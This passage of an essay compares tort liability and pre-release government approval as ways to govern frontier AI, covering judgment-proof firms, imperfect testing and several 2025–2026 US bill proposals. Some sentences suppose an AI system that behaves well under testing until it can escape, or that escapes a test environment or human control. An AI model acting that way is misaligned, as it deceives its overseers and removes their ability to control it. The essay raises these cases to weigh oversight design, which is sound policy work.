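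The same reasoning applies to extinction, which no form of damages can cover. In that example, the best level of spending on care is about $27 billion. A firm that disobeyed a rule requiring this would save about $24 billion, so a fine of just over $24 billion would be enough to make it comply if detection were certain. When violations are hard to detect, however, a safety rule has its own judgment-proof problem. If the regulator caught only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $240 billion, which the firm would again be unable to pay.

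Chen and Hua reach a compatible result in a model published in the *Economic Journal*. They find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research into AI's general risks, but not the right amount of research aimed at reducing extreme risk. In that case, regulation that limits the risk can perform better.

The main objection to requiring approval in advance is that regulators know less than developers. In the worked example, the regulator already knows the best amount to spend, $4.6 billion, and what to spend it on. A real regulator might demand expensive tests that find nothing, or overlook a cheap precaution. Friedman's example is a rule that covers only models above a certain number of parameters, which would be useless once smaller models became dangerous.

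Outside experts can narrow the gap, but Ramakrishnan notes that many used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testers also have a reason not to upset developers, because they depend on them for access to models.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, accept that regulators may fall behind and that the industry may influence them. If forced to choose, they would still probably prefer regulation, since liability cannot make a company guard against harm it could never pay for. They would use both, because courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and liability can encourage a company to do more than the rules require.

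Shavell's 1984 work also supports using both regulation and liability. A regulator that sets one standard for every company will ask too little of the most dangerous ones. The threat of damages can lead those companies to exceed the standard, but only for harms they could largely pay for, so liability won't correct mistakes in the standard for the worst catastrophes.

### What approval before release adds

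Under a rule that requires approval, unlike an ordinary safety rule, a developer cannot release its model until the government agrees. The government therefore doesn't need to detect a hidden violation later or collect a large fine. It can also make the developer supply the evidence for its decision. Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from testing their models, but a company that cannot sell its model without test results has a strong reason to run the tests.

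Several proposals would give the American government some power of this kind:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025), from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Senate negotiators have discussed a duty to design models to prevent catastrophes and a government power to block unsafe ones, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. Companies could appeal to a federal court.
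- Anthropic's draft bill would require testing and regular access for independent evaluators. The government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

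None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, but their differences matter for the worst outcomes. Under Anthropic's draft, an official could block a model only if there was an imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control. An official who suspected that a model might escape control in two years could probably not block it. If the developer had to prove safety instead, the same uncertainty would keep the model off the market.

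The SAFE AI Act combines approval with liability. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would raise the chance that they pay but not the amount they can pay. Its other powers could address the risk of extinction because the government would use them before a catastrophe. These include limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

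### What approval still depends on

Requiring approval in advance works only as well as the tests used to decide it. Suppose one model in a hundred would cause a catastrophe, and the government's tests catch 60% of the dangerous models but also fail 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the government would block six dangerous ones and approve four, and it would also block about 50 safe ones. The risk from an approved model would fall from 1% to about 0.4%, but roughly nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. That could be justified if a catastrophe would kill millions, but developers would have plenty of real errors to complain about.

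Like near-miss lawsuits, the tests would probably miss the patient AI system that behaves well until it can escape.

A permit to release a model would come too late to prevent some harms. Developers use their models internally before selling them, and Ramakrishnan warns that a model could escape from a test environment and do harm outside. A thief could also steal a model that the government had refused to approve. To prevent these harms, the government would also need to supervise training and internal use. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act might see these earlier stages.

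In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to plans that let developers choose among competing private auditors to test their systems, because an auditor that needs customers has a reason to be lenient. He would instead require liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Insurance is a good solution for accidents an insurer could pay for, but not for extinction.

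Government testers wouldn't depend on developers for business, but they wouldn't pay damages for a catastrophe either. A company will complain immediately if an official delays a useful model, but nobody would be left to hold the official to account for approving one that ended humanity. Requiring approval gives the decision to people who don't profit from the release, but it still relies on them to take that risk seriously.
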